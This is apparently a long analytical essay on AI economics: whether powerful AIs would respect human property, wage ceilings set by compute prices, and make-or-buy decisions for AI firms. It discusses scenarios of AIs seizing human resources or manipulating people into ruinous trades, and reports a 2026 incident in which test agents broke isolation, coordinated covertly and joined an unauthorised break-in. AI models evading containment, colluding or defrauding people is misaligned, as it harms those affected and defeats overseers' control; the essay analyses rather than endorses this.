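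Assadi names three situations in which the argument breaks down. In the first, a single AI becomes powerful enough to need nobody else. He puts the chance of runaway software improvement, which could produce such an AI, at 5 to 10 per cent, though this figure rests on disputed assumptions about takeoff. In another, AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property rules to protect them from each other. Assadi doubts this, because even perfectly rational parties can hide information from each other and can't always bind themselves to keep a promise. AIs may be better than people at sharing information and committing to promises, but their networks are opaque even to the AIs themselves.

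The remaining possibility is that AIs protect each other's property but not people's. Assadi asks why they would divide that way and not into groups that each include both AIs and people. He notes that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, though it is far better organised than he is. If people deny AIs all rights, however, they create a natural coalition of AIs against themselves.

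American settlers took most of the native peoples' land while their own titles stayed secure, so a property system can exclude a whole population without collapsing. Assadi replies that taking the land was partly a mistake even on selfish grounds, because when the government broke its treaties with the Cherokees, other tribes stopped trusting its offers and its wars with them became more costly. He considers the British colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything benefited the colonisers. He infers that seizure is most likely if a powerful and separate society of AIs suddenly confronts ours, and less likely if AIs develop gradually inside organisations that people also own. But contact in America went on for centuries, which suggests that gradual contact alone does not prevent seizure.

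Hanson has long held a similar view. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, people could retire on a small share of the world's wealth, much as old people keep their savings although the young could take them. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that someone would have to enforce this arrangement. People couldn't do it once AIs held most of the power, so some AIs would have to be reliably on their side, and building such AIs is the problem that the legal approach was meant to avoid. Assadi answers that the AIs would enforce it out of self-interest. This is plausible only while no AI can win alone and no group of AIs can agree to leave people out.

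### How growing power moves each term

| Term | Effect of a more powerful AI | What could offset this |
|---|---|---|
| R, the value of the resources | Rises, because the AI can make more from the same land and energy | The AI's wants are limited |
| T, the value of continued trade | Can rise for a while, but eventually falls if the AI outgrows what people can sell | The AI improves mainly at what it already does best |
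| C, the expected cost of conflict | Falls, because the AI is likelier to win and can do less damage in winning | Human defences improve, or other AIs keep pace and rely on the same laws |

The effect on trade is the least certain. Salib and Goldstein expect T to grow with the AI's power, because a more capable AI gives up more when it spends time on lesser tasks. If their AI became ten times better at finding primes but no better at maintaining servers, each hour of computing it saved by trading with people would yield ten times as many primes. But if it became ten times better at both, trade would save it only a tenth as much computing, and its gain would stay the same. In the worked model, the AI's gain from trade rose at first and then fell as the AI outgrew the supply of human work.

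How much an AI would lose in a conflict depends on how strong it is compared with everyone who might resist it. In a worldwide takeoff, other AIs could keep those losses high even after people had become too weak to matter. In a local takeoff, the leading AI would have more use for other people's resources and would risk less by taking them.

An AI might also get people's resources without a fight. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that AIs much smarter than people could talk them into bad decisions or sell them addictive products, until a series of voluntary trades left them with almost nothing. The AI would gain most of R while keeping C close to zero, and a legal system that enforced contracts would protect its gains.

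## What humans could still sell to an AI, and at what price

If nobody can take property by force or fraud, people can refuse any bargain that would leave them worse off, but nobody has to offer them one good enough to live on. The price an AI would pay for a person's work depends on what the same work would cost from a machine.

### Why scarce compute leaves work for people

Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reissued with clarifications in 2026), argues that people could keep good jobs even if AI became better than them at everything, because AI needs compute, which is always limited, and human work doesn't. In his example, a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value through an hour of medical work, or $2,000 through electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour. Using the compute for medicine would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering,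 so the human doctor keeps the job despite producing a fifth as much as the AI would.

The doctor's pay still depends on the price of compute. A human appointment is worth a fifth of an AI appointment, so a clinic could replace it with a fifth of a unit of compute. At $2,000 a unit, the replacement would cost $400, and the clinic has no reason to pay that for an appointment worth $200. But if compute becomes plentiful and the price falls to $500 a unit, the replacement costs $100, so the doctor can charge at most $100. At $50 a unit, the doctor can charge at most $10.

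Technologists often tell Smith that he underestimates how cheap compute will get. He replies that no amount of compute would make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society has more to spend on AI's best uses, which raises the opportunity cost of using it for anything else. That may be true of AI's work as a whole, but wages depend on what one more unit of compute is worth, which can fall even as the total value of AI's work rises.

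Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, explains how prices would adjust to keep people employed. A person is the cheaper choice for a task if

w/L < c/A

where w is the hourly wage, L is how much the person produces in an hour, c is the price of a unit of compute, and A is how much the AI produces with that unit. If AI gets better at every task, firms want more compute and less labour. Wages then fall relative to the price of compute until people are the cheaper choice for something again.

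Suppose a unit of compute costs $50 and does five times as much as a person does in an hour. People get the work if they charge less than $10 an hour. If AI becomes ten times as productive and the price of compute stays at $50, they have to charge less than $1. If the price of compute also rises tenfold, they can still charge almost $10. Hendrickson also expects a richer economy to divide work into finer tasks and invent new ones that need people. He acknowledges that comparative advantage would be little comfort if wages fell to the least a person can live on. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that the principle doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or what they will pay.

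Smith later said he meant only that good jobs are possible, provided something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, which is a more modest claim than his title makes. In September, Smith (2026) wrote in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* that human labour was alive and well. That observation is relevant to present AI, but it doesn't test what happens once AI can do every job better.

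### The most an employer would pay

Restrepo works out what wages would be in an economy where AI can do all valuable work. If AI is already doing some of a worker's job, an extra hour from the worker frees the compute that would have done the same work. The hour is therefore worth what that compute costs, and an employer who had to pay more would use the compute instead. This gives a ceiling:

wage ≤ compute needed to do an hour of the person's work × price of compute

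Hendrickson's condition is the same rule rearranged, since L/A is the amount of compute that replaces an hour of human work.

In Restrepo's model, people earn the most by doing whatever work within their skills would take AI the most compute. He also expects AI to leave some work entirely to people, mostly work that the economy could keep growing without, such as crafts or hospitality. These jobs pay less than the ceiling, and automating them would become worthwhile if their pay rose above it. They stay human partly because so many people compete for them, which holds their pay down.

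Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the low estimate, replacing a person takes ten chips, so the wage can't exceed $20 an hour. If the rent falls to 2 cents an hour, the ceiling falls to 20 cents. A person who needs $20,000 a year and works 2,000 hours has to earn $10 an hour, which is well above that ceiling.

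Many tasks need much less computation than a brain performs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) estimates that language models need 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second to reason.

| Operations per second needed to do the work | Highest hourly wage if a chip costs $2 an hour | Highest hourly wage if a chip costs 2 cents an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 cents | 0.02 cents |
| 10^16 | $20 | 20 cents |
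| 10^18 | $2,000 | $20 |

At the higher price, people can live on work that requires at least 5 × 10^15 operations a second. At the lower price, the work must require a hundred times as many. The brain estimates are therefore little help in predicting pay for a task that a language model can already do well. That pay could fall far below a living wage, even at $2 a chip.

These figures assume a fixed cost of living, but cheap compute would also make many goods cheaper. If the cost of living fell a hundredfold along with the price of compute, a 20-cent wage would buy as much as $20 did before. The wage's buying power therefore depends on the price of compute relative to the price of the things people need. In Restrepo's basic model, which leaves out scarce land and energy, this relative price settles at a constant level.

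Wages can also hold steady while labour's share of total income becomes tiny. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second. At the low estimate, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times as much. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would match those brains in about five years. Five years after that, the ceiling would keep labour's share of income below 0.001 per cent, even if nobody's pay had fallen.

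### Why physical work might stay human for longer

Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, can take a machine far more computing than things people find hard, such as logic. Bara estimates that skilled movement by robots needs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second. By the ceiling formula, a plumber could then charge much more than an accountant before a machine became cheaper. But if accountants retrain as plumbers, competition could push plumbers' pay well below the ceiling.

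Bara extends Restrepo's model by supposing that AI can never do some essential physical tasks. In one version, cognitive and physical work each account for half of spending, so labour still receives half of all income once AI does all the cognitive work, however much compute there is. The extension drops Restrepo's assumption that every task has a finite cost to automate. Bara presents it as dropping an assumption that every task costs the same to automate, but Restrepo already lets the cost differ between tasks.

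If every kind of human work takes a finite amount of compute to replace, a high requirement only delays when AI can do it. In Bara's numerical example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute to replace as an hour of cognitive work, and compute grows about 22 per cent a year. AI can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

The example contains two errors of scale with opposite effects. Bara treats an estimate of the world's operations per second as a total for the year, which makes compute look about 30 million times too scarce, and counts the labour of only about 500,000 full-time workers. With the right total and 3.5 billion workers, there is already enough compute for the cognitive work, and there would be enough for the physical work after about 50 years. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, there would be enough for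 the physical work in less than five years. The paradox is a good reason to expect physical work to stay human for longer. Compute alone might not delay its automation by decades, although a shortage of robots could.

### Why wages could rise before they fall

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson tries to reconcile the fact that machines have long raised wages with the fear that they will eventually lower them. In his model, output depends on many kinds of job, and doing one of them better makes the others more valuable. While computers do only a few jobs, cheaper computers raise the value of the jobs people still do, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers do most jobs, people compete with them directly, and wages fall with the price of computers.

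The link to computer prices comes from what a buyer needs to earn back. A computer's yearly earnings have to cover the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer ones get cheaper:

yearly earnings = price × (interest rate + yearly rate at which the price falls)

If computer prices halve every two years and interest rates stay the same, these earnings also halve every two years, and so does the pay of anyone doing the same work. A wage of $40 an hour drops to $10 after four years and $1.25 after ten. Hanson warns that wages could fall below what people need to live on if machines cost less than that to run.

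With what Hanson considers conservative numbers, growth in the whole economy would rise from 4.3 per cent a year to 45 per cent, so output would double every 18 months. Computers could also take over jobs quickly. Suppose people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way along the scale as in one a quarter of the way along. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22 per cent a year, computers would go from doing a quarter of all kinds of job to three quarters in about four years.

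High wages in the first phase would therefore be a poor guide to wages in the second. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers should hope for AI to be much better than people at the jobs it replaces, because that would lower prices and make the remaining human work more valuable. This argument assumes that some human work remains. Smith describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages suddenly drop when machines take over the last task, because people are then no longer essential, only a poor substitute for machines.

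In Restrepo's model, wages can change gradually or suddenly, depending on what limits automation. If AI can do the work but compute is scarce, wages change gradually, and total pay keeps rising even though workers in some jobs earn less for a time. If compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate a task, the people who do it can earn a large premium until someone finds out how. Their pay then falls at once to the cost of the compute that replaces them.

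Hanson and Restrepo disagree about what happens after that. In Hanson's main model, computers keep getting cheaper to build and each extra one adds less to output, so wages keep falling. In Restrepo's basic model, each extra unit of compute adds as much as the last, and wages level off. If AI also does scientific research that makes all compute more productive, his formula implies that wages would rise as technology improved, though more slowly than output. So wages depend on whether new uses for compute raise its value faster than new supply lowers it. Smith thinks they will, but we can't tell from either model whether he is right.

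### When even free labour costs too much

Hiring a person has costs besides the wage. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that Smith leaves out transaction costs, because for many tasks explaining the job to a person would take longer than an AI would need to finish it. People would also make more mistakes. A patient may refuse a human surgeon, however low the price, if an AI surgeon has a better survival rate. Most jobs also use materials or equipment that an AI could put to better use.

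These costs lower the highest wage an employer would pay. Suppose that, before wages and compute, employing a person costs $1 an hour more than using a machine because of spoiled materials and accidents. If the compute to do the work costs $20 an hour, an employer could still pay $19. If it costs 20 cents, the employer would lose 80 cents an hour even if the person worked for nothing. The time an AI spends explaining the job gets cheaper along with compute, but a ruined part may not. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees a sale only if these costs stay below the value of the compute that the person saves.

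A reader of the essay answers that AI's other uses would make it so expensive that people would be worth hiring despite their mistakes. This argument works when an error only means redoing a cheap job. It doesn't help much with surgery or driving a van through a crowded street, where one error could cost more than years of saved compute.

People also need time to learn new work. Smith himself worries that AI might take over medicine and then, a decade later, become so valuable elsewhere that human doctors would be worth hiring again, but by then medical schools would have declined.

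### Horses, land and energy

*You are not a horse* (2026), an essay that disputes the comparison between workers and horses, reports that the United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, but that farm horses and mules had fallen to about 3 million by 1960. The horse population grew for most of a century of mechanisation before machines replaced the animals, which resembles the two phases of Hanson's model. Human workers in the first phase would likewise have little warning that machines would later replace them.

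Smith argues that horses lost out because they needed stables on urban land and people to look after them, and motor vehicles made both more valuable for other purposes. Food wasn't the problem, since it was getting cheaper. He thinks humans would compete with AI's owners for energy, and that the owners could bid up its price beyond what other people could afford if energy were all they needed to make more compute.

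Suppose compute becomes so cheap that electricity is its only significant cost, and the machines that replace a worker draw 1 kilowatt. In a 2,000-hour working year they use 2,000 kilowatt-hours, so the worker can't earn more in a year than that electricity costs. A human body, at about 100 watts, uses roughly 880 kilowatt-hours a year. At the same price per kilowatt-hour, the energy in the worker's food would take nearly half the wage, before paying for housing or the land to grow the food. If the machines drew less than about 440 watts, the wage wouldn't cover even that energy.

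Markets have sometimes directed scarce resources away from people who needed them to live. Smith mentions the cash crops that may have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s, when millions died. But he doubts that AI could turn energy into compute so easily. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little. Something other than energy must therefore be making chips expensive, and people don't compete with AI for most of what goes into a chip factory. This would stop protecting people if an AI learned to build chips cheaply.

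### What people would pay other people for

The ceiling assumes that buyers don't care who does the work, but some do. Chess fans still watch human grandmasters, although computers can easily beat them. People may believe that a human should make certain decisions, such as how long someone spends in prison, even if a machine would decide more consistently. Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for most missing human contact, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that knew them perfectly and was never tired. This argument is more persuasive for therapy, where people want to get better, than for a chess match.

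But these are human tastes, and an AI buying for its own purposes might not share them. People who sold performances or judgement would mostly sell to each other and to AI's owners, so their pay would depend on how much money people still had.

AI companies might have their own reasons to pay people to check an AI's work and take responsibility for it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that pay for any measurable work will fall towards the cost of compute, while checking results and insuring against failures become more valuable. They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing routine jobs, which AI would take first, and experts who write down what they know help to train their replacements. That could raise the remaining checkers' pay for a while.

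*You are not a horse* argues that human labour becomes worthless only if no money anyone spends reaches a worker at any stage of production. When AI makes one thing cheaper, people spend what they save on something else, which may involve human work. Suppose AI takes over 85 per cent of spending, and labour makes up 30 per cent of the cost of everything else. Labour would then receive 4.5 per cent of all income. If it receives 60 per cent now, the economy would have to grow about 13-fold to keep total pay the same. That would take about 60 years if output doubled every 16 years, but less than six if it doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's model. The essay presents 4.5 per cent as a lower bound, but this depends on the two assumed percentages.

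The essay offers suggestive evidence that people's taste for human work will last. It cites research that attributes more than three quarters of the historical shift towards services to rising incomes rather than changing prices. In an experiment, making an artwork exclusive added 44 per cent to its value if a person had made it and 21 per cent if an AI had. But most services needed human workers when spending shifted towards them, so people may have wanted the care or the meal more than the person who provided it.

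Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild taste for human work could have a large effect. Suppose machine-made goods can give a person up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services can add at most 1 more. If K is the amount of machine-made goods per person and L the amount of human services, satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Prices depend on how much buyers value one more unit. With L fixed at 1, labour's share of spending is 12 per cent when K is 2, 52 per cent when K is 5, and 99 per cent when K is 10. The share rises because people end up with so many machine-made goods that another is worth almost nothing, while human time stays scarce.

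Forethought nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero. Land and historical artefacts are scarce too, and people may keep spending more on lawyers or weapons because their rivals do. Human services also take up the customer's time, so a concert has to compete with whatever entertainment AI can provide. If that is good enough, some people wouldn't go to the concert even if it were free. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up about 1.1 per cent of the American economy, and the sector's wages make up less than 0.6 per cent. Demand for human performers would have to grow enormously to support everyone, and a few stars might receive most of the money.

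Hanson's model gives a similar result if services that only people can provide keep labour's share at 5 per cent, down from 25. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise with it. By his formula, wages would recover from their initial fivefold drop in about five and a half years, but workers without savings would have to live on reduced wages until then.

### Owning AI or limiting it

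People could also live on what they own. In Hanson's model, income per person can rise quickly while wages collapse, provided people keep a constant share of the capital. Suppose a household's investments bring in $1,000 a year and grow with an economy that doubles every 18 months. After ten years they bring in about $100,000 a year, while a wage that halves every two years has fallen to 1/32 of its starting level. A household that starts with no investments gets none of this growth.

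Restrepo therefore suggests paying everyone an income from AI's gains, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the income from it. He expects rents to rise if land stays scarce, which would protect workers who own land, but tenants could still lose. Smith adds that an AI might one day demand to own the equipment it runs on, and its profits would then no longer go to people.

Smith prefers laws that keep data centres from using too much of the land and energy people need. Governments could also tax AI's owners. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that this replaces an economic guarantee with a political one, since Smith is now relying on governments not to let people starve. This description is fair, and Smith largely accepts it in the reissued post.

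Limits on data centres would help workers by leaving more energy and land for other uses and by keeping compute expensive, which raises the ceiling on wages. For work that needs 10^16 operations a second, the ceiling is $20 an hour if a chip costs $2 an hour, but 20 cents if the chip's price falls to 2 cents. The limits would also prevent everything the extra compute would have produced, including medicines and cheaper goods that workers would have wanted too. A country acting alone could protect its own land and electricity, but its accountants would still have to compete with data centres abroad.

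## Whether markets or one large organisation would cost an AI less

An organisation incurs transaction costs when it buys an input and management costs when it makes the input itself. For almost ninety years, the standard question about the size of firms has been which of these costs is higher.

### Why firms exist

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why anyone organises production inside firms. Economists usually described prices as directing resources to wherever they earn the most, but a worker who changes departments usually does so because a manager tells him to. Coase answered that using prices has a cost, because a buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

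According to Coase, specialists like those in Adam Smith's pin workshop share an employer when that is cheaper than trading with each other. Smith's account of the workshop didn't explain why they shared one.

Managing also has a cost, which is why one firm doesn't make everything. Coase thought that as a firm takes on more work, each extra task becomes harder to organise, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and machines. He expected these problems to grow faster when the work is varied, spread over many places or subject to changing prices. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction itself costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

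The make-or-buy rule therefore needs a term for management. An AI should make an input if

cost of production inside + cost of managing it < price outside + cost of using the market

AI could lower both the cost of managing and the cost of using the market, since an AI that can negotiate with a factory can probably also run one. Coase noticed that the telephone had both effects. It made distant branches easier to manage, which favoured larger firms, but it also made outside suppliers easier to deal with. Firms would shrink if the second effect was stronger.

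Cutting the costs of arranging purchases and managing work by the same proportion can still change the decision. Suppose an AI can buy a part for $10 and spend $3 arranging the purchase, or make it for $9 and spend $5 managing the work. Buying costs $13 and making costs $14, so it buys. If better AI cuts both overheads by two thirds, buying costs $11 and making costs about $10.67, so it makes the part. If the outside supplier were the cheaper producer, the same cut could lead an AI that was making the part to start buying it. As both overheads approach zero, the work goes to whoever can produce at the lower cost, which again depends on opportunity costs and scale.

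### Equipment that only one customer can use

The economist Oliver Williamson extended Coase's theory by explaining why some purchases are riskier than others. As *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) summarises his explanation, people can't foresee everything, they sometimes take advantage of each other, and they may have to invest in assets that are worth much less outside one business relationship. Contracts can't remove all of the resulting risk, so it can be safer to own the asset.

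An AI might want a machine of its own unusual design. To make it, a supplier would have to spend $10 million on a production line that would be worth only $2 million to anyone else. Once the line exists, the AI can offer only slightly over $2 million for its use, and the supplier would lose more by refusing. A supplier that expects this won't build the line. The AI faces a similar risk if it designs a data centre around one supplier's part, because the supplier can then raise the price. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

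A fast-changing AI could make the problem worse, because it would struggle to specify in advance what it will need. Coase pointed out that the longer a contract lasts, the less a buyer can specify what the seller should do. General-purpose robots could reduce the problem, because they would lose less value than a specialised production line if the customer left.

AI might also make promises easier to trust. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe theoretical work in which programs that read each other's source code can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. A supplier that could read the AI's code and see that it would pay the agreed price could safely build the line. But reading the code of today's AI systems would prove little, because neural networks are so opaque.

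### Why AI could lead to more buying

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to cut the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, and predict that this will significantly change what firms make and what they buy. Learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side has kept to them are mostly office work, which agents could do for very little.

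They expect bargaining to change as well. People settle partly because their time is scarce, but an agent is limited mainly by compute, so it can ask many sellers for quotes at once and keep negotiating for months. Agents could also hide who is buying. Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that the owners wouldn't raise their prices, and a large AI would have the same reason to conceal its plans.

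Other effects could cancel some of these savings. If inquiries cost nothing to send, sellers will receive far too many of them, as employers already do with job applications written by AI. Sellers may respond by charging for inquiries. The internet company Cloudflare, for instance, lets websites charge AI agents that read their pages. Firms may also make their prices harder to compare. Price differences between sellers persisted on the internet, although many economists had expected it to eliminate them.

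*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) gives a more specific reason to expect more buying. When companies connect their systems in pairs, the connections grow roughly with the square of the number of companies. A hundred companies need up to 4,950 connections, and the next to join adds up to a hundred more. If they all use one standard, a hundred companies need only a hundred connections, and the next adds one. Specialist suppliers also spread the cost of keeping up with a changing field over many customers.

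Checking suppliers' work is the weak point in Klein and Wieczorek's argument, which they say works only if the cost of verifying a job rises more slowly than the number of suppliers. That is plausible when a buyer can test each part separately, but less so when the parts fail only in combination. They concede that AI can make a firm cheaper to manage, but they expect complexity to limit large firms anyway, because no central planner can process all the information spread across an economy. They founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of market, so they have a stake in the answer.

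Customers can start buying from more suppliers without making any less themselves. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, say that customers who want specialised AI can build it, buy a finished product or assemble one from separate suppliers. Few customers build their own, because specialists have spread the development costs over many buyers. Agents make assembling cheaper, so customers may switch from finished products to components. The number of suppliers would then rise, but that would not be evidence of a shift from making to buying.

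A firm can also keep doing work itself after it becomes cheap to buy, because the firm is still responsible for mistakes. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar argue that a firm will readily buy work that is easy to check and whose risk it can pass to the seller. It might buy a service that extracts figures from documents but keep the final approval of an audit in-house. An AI would likewise have less reason to make a bolt it can test in a second than a control system whose faults might appear only after a year.

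### Why AI could lead to larger organisations

Hadfield and Koh suspect that the limits on the size of firms come from human nature. People can pass on only part of what they know, and only slowly. Most would also rather not work, so employers have to supervise them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers might be able to train them not to shirk. If so, an organisation of AI agents could grow far beyond the size at which a human one becomes unmanageable.

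Hadfield and Koh give two reasons why an AI would want to run one large organisation. The first is scale. Whatever one copy of the AI learns can improve all the others, as in Drexler's fleet of self-driving cars, so costs may fall as output rises. The second is scope, the range of things an organisation makes, which bears more directly on in-house production. Skills that an AI learns in one industry may be useful in another, and lower management costs let a firm keep many different skills. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which many specialised firms suddenly give way to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

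Faster communication could also help AIs with different owners, because they can exchange messages as quickly as copies of one AI can. Copies within a single organisation have fewer reasons to hide information from each other, but only if they share a goal. Hadfield and Koh stress that developers can't yet be sure what their systems are optimising for, and an organisation whose copies secretly pursued other goals would again need to supervise them.

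Copies of an AI also tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand copies checking a design may all miss a fault that some people in a group of a thousand might notice. An AI might therefore pay an outsider to check its work even if it did everything else itself.

### Competence, coordination and the best size of a firm

Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of enormous AI firms but don't work out when they would appear. *Organizing Intelligence*, which Koh wrote with the economist Alex Imas and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, works this out using a model that separates an agent's competence, or how well it does its own tasks, from its coordination, or how well it works with others.

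In the main example, a firm with m workers produces this much per worker:

L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y* − 1)

L is the firm's competence, and y* is the average coordination of its workers. The number φ, which is 1.75 in the example, measures the gain from dividing up the work. That gain makes the middle factor rise quickly at first and then level off. The last factor falls as the firm grows if y* is below 1, because each worker has to keep track of more colleagues. Output per worker peaks where the two effects balance, at

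m = φ/(1 − y*) − 1

The example gives most people a coordination of 0.75, so the best firm size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. Six programmers produce 5.0 units each in one firm and 3.6 each alone. Twelve programmers in one firm produce only 4.8 each, so they do better as two firms of six.

The formula for the best firm size doesn't include competence, so an AI that becomes ten times better at its tasks produces ten times as much but has no more reason to form large firms. If its coordination rises to 0.95, however, the best size is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1, there is no best size, because each additional copy makes the others more productive.

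Output per copy need not change hugely as soon as coordination passes 1. By the formula, if coordination is 1.05, a firm of a million copies produces about 41 per cent more per copy than a firm of a thousand. If coordination is 0.95, the best size is 34 copies, and a firm of 34,000 produces about 25 per cent less per copy than a firm of that size. An outside supplier's better location or cheaper energy could outweigh either difference.

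The example has 14 people: six programmers, six writers and two coordinators. The programmers and writers score 9 at their own task and 1 at the other. The coordinators are poor at both tasks but have a coordination of 0.97. Firms can also rent copies of an AI for 1 unit of money each. They sell to two markets, a huge one that absorbs any amount and a small one that takes at most 200 units. The example covers four kinds of AI. "Minimal AGI" is about as good as the average person working alone. "Supercompetent" AI is better than everyone at both tasks, "supercooperative" AI has a coordination above 1, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) has both advantages.

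| | AI's skill at each task | AI's coordination | Wage of programmers and writers | Wage of coordinators | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.7 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.7 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 13 |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

People can get a wage of 0.25 without working for any of these firms. Coordinators earn more than the others when AI is supercompetent, because they make teams of very productive AI copies work better. They lose this advantage once the AI coordinates better than they do.

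In every row, programmers and writers earn enough to buy about 14 units of their own product, but their wages fall because that product becomes much cheaper relative to compute. They keep their jobs alongside ASI only in the small market, where an AI firm can't grow large enough to produce cheaply. A single AI firm takes over the huge market. *Organizing Intelligence* limits this result to AI that has only just become superintelligent.

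Improving an AI's coordination can also displace people more suddenly than improving its skill. In a version of the example where people can earn 1 unit elsewhere, raising the AI's skill from 3 to about 3.3 gradually removes the last programmers and writers from a firm that also uses AI. Raising its coordination past about 0.85 puts all twelve people out of work at once, because all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms. An improvement in coordination that large might not show up on any test of an individual model.

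### From the size of a firm to what it makes

The model describes how large a firm grows in one market. Its firms hire people and rent compute but never buy inputs from each other. Even the giant AI firm rents all its compute at a fixed price. The model therefore applies only indirectly to whether a firm would make its own inputs.

An AI that could manage a million copies of itself without losing productivity could put some of them to work on its inputs. This would remove one of Coase's limits on the size of a firm, but not the limit he thought came from variety. Coordinating a million copies that write software may be much easier than coordinating copies that mine copper, build turbines and grow crystals, so an AI might manage the software work well and still buy its copper.

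Poor coordination in large teams wouldn't necessarily lead an AI to buy what it needs. One owner could run a thousand teams of 34 copies instead of one team of 34,000. The model would count them as a thousand firms, but anything they made for their owner would still be in-house production. The limit on size is a reason to buy only if the teams depend on each other's work and if prices and contracts would coordinate them better than instructions would.

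*Organizing Intelligence* warns against reading its result as a forecast of one giant firm. Regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent it. Demand also limits a firm's size. Once a firm serves its whole market, further improvements shrink it, because it can produce the same amount with fewer copies.

### How well AI agents work together

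*Organizing Intelligence* cites evidence that current AI falls well below a coordination of 1. Cemri and colleagues found in 2025 that teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, depending on the system. The agents misunderstood each other, lost information when passing work on or didn't check it properly. Kim and colleagues found in the same year that adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 per cent on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Groups of agents without central control multiplied errors by up to 17.

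Models have improved a great deal since those studies, but work from 2026 reaches a similar conclusion. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that a team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so a hundred agents would produce only 9 to 23 times as much as one. With these powers as the AI's coordination in the formula above, the best team size is between two and five copies. This range is rough because the value of φ is only illustrative. Ord's estimate also leaves out the time saved by working in parallel, which could be the main reason for using a team.

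Noam Brown, who works on AI reasoning at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs came from coordination between agents. Most came from single agents working for longer. When developers train agents as a team, the agents tend to end up working independently.

One incident suggests that agents can coordinate on a large scale without any such training. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents were in cybersecurity tests that were meant to keep them apart. They discovered a shared store of software packages, turned it into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then joined an unauthorised break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. *Organizing Intelligence* treats this as a failure of coordination, because the agents acted on false beliefs about how the tests would be graded and neglected their assigned work. It was a failure from the testers'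 point of view, but 700 agents joining one operation is also hard to reconcile with a best team size of five. Getting agents to act together may be easier than getting them to do so on the right task.

Data on companies is harder to interpret. The same paper cites research finding that startups built around AI employ 25 per cent fewer people than similar startups. This could mean they buy more from other firms, or that AI agents do the work in-house. Employee counts can't distinguish between these explanations, so *Organizing Intelligence* recommends that researchers also measure how much compute firms use to run agents.

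### Keeping a step that people do more cheaply

Even when every person and AI copy is ready to work, moving a job between them takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* gives an example of a job with three steps. A person can do each step by hand, or ask an AI to do it and then check the result. If the check fails, the AI tries again. We can treat the times as minutes.

| | Time for a person to do it | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
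|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two. Checking the AI's work on the second would take nearly 12 minutes on average, compared with 6 minutes to do the step by hand. Only the third takes less time with AI, at about 4.4 minutes. This division of the work takes 35.4 minutes in total.

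If the AI does all three steps in a row, a person checks only the final result, which takes 4 minutes. An attempt succeeds about 26 per cent of the time, so the AI needs 3.9 attempts on average, which take 15.6 minutes to check. If the AI handed the second step to a person, someone would also have to do or check the first step, which takes 25 minutes. The AI therefore does the second step itself, even though a person would do it in half the time.

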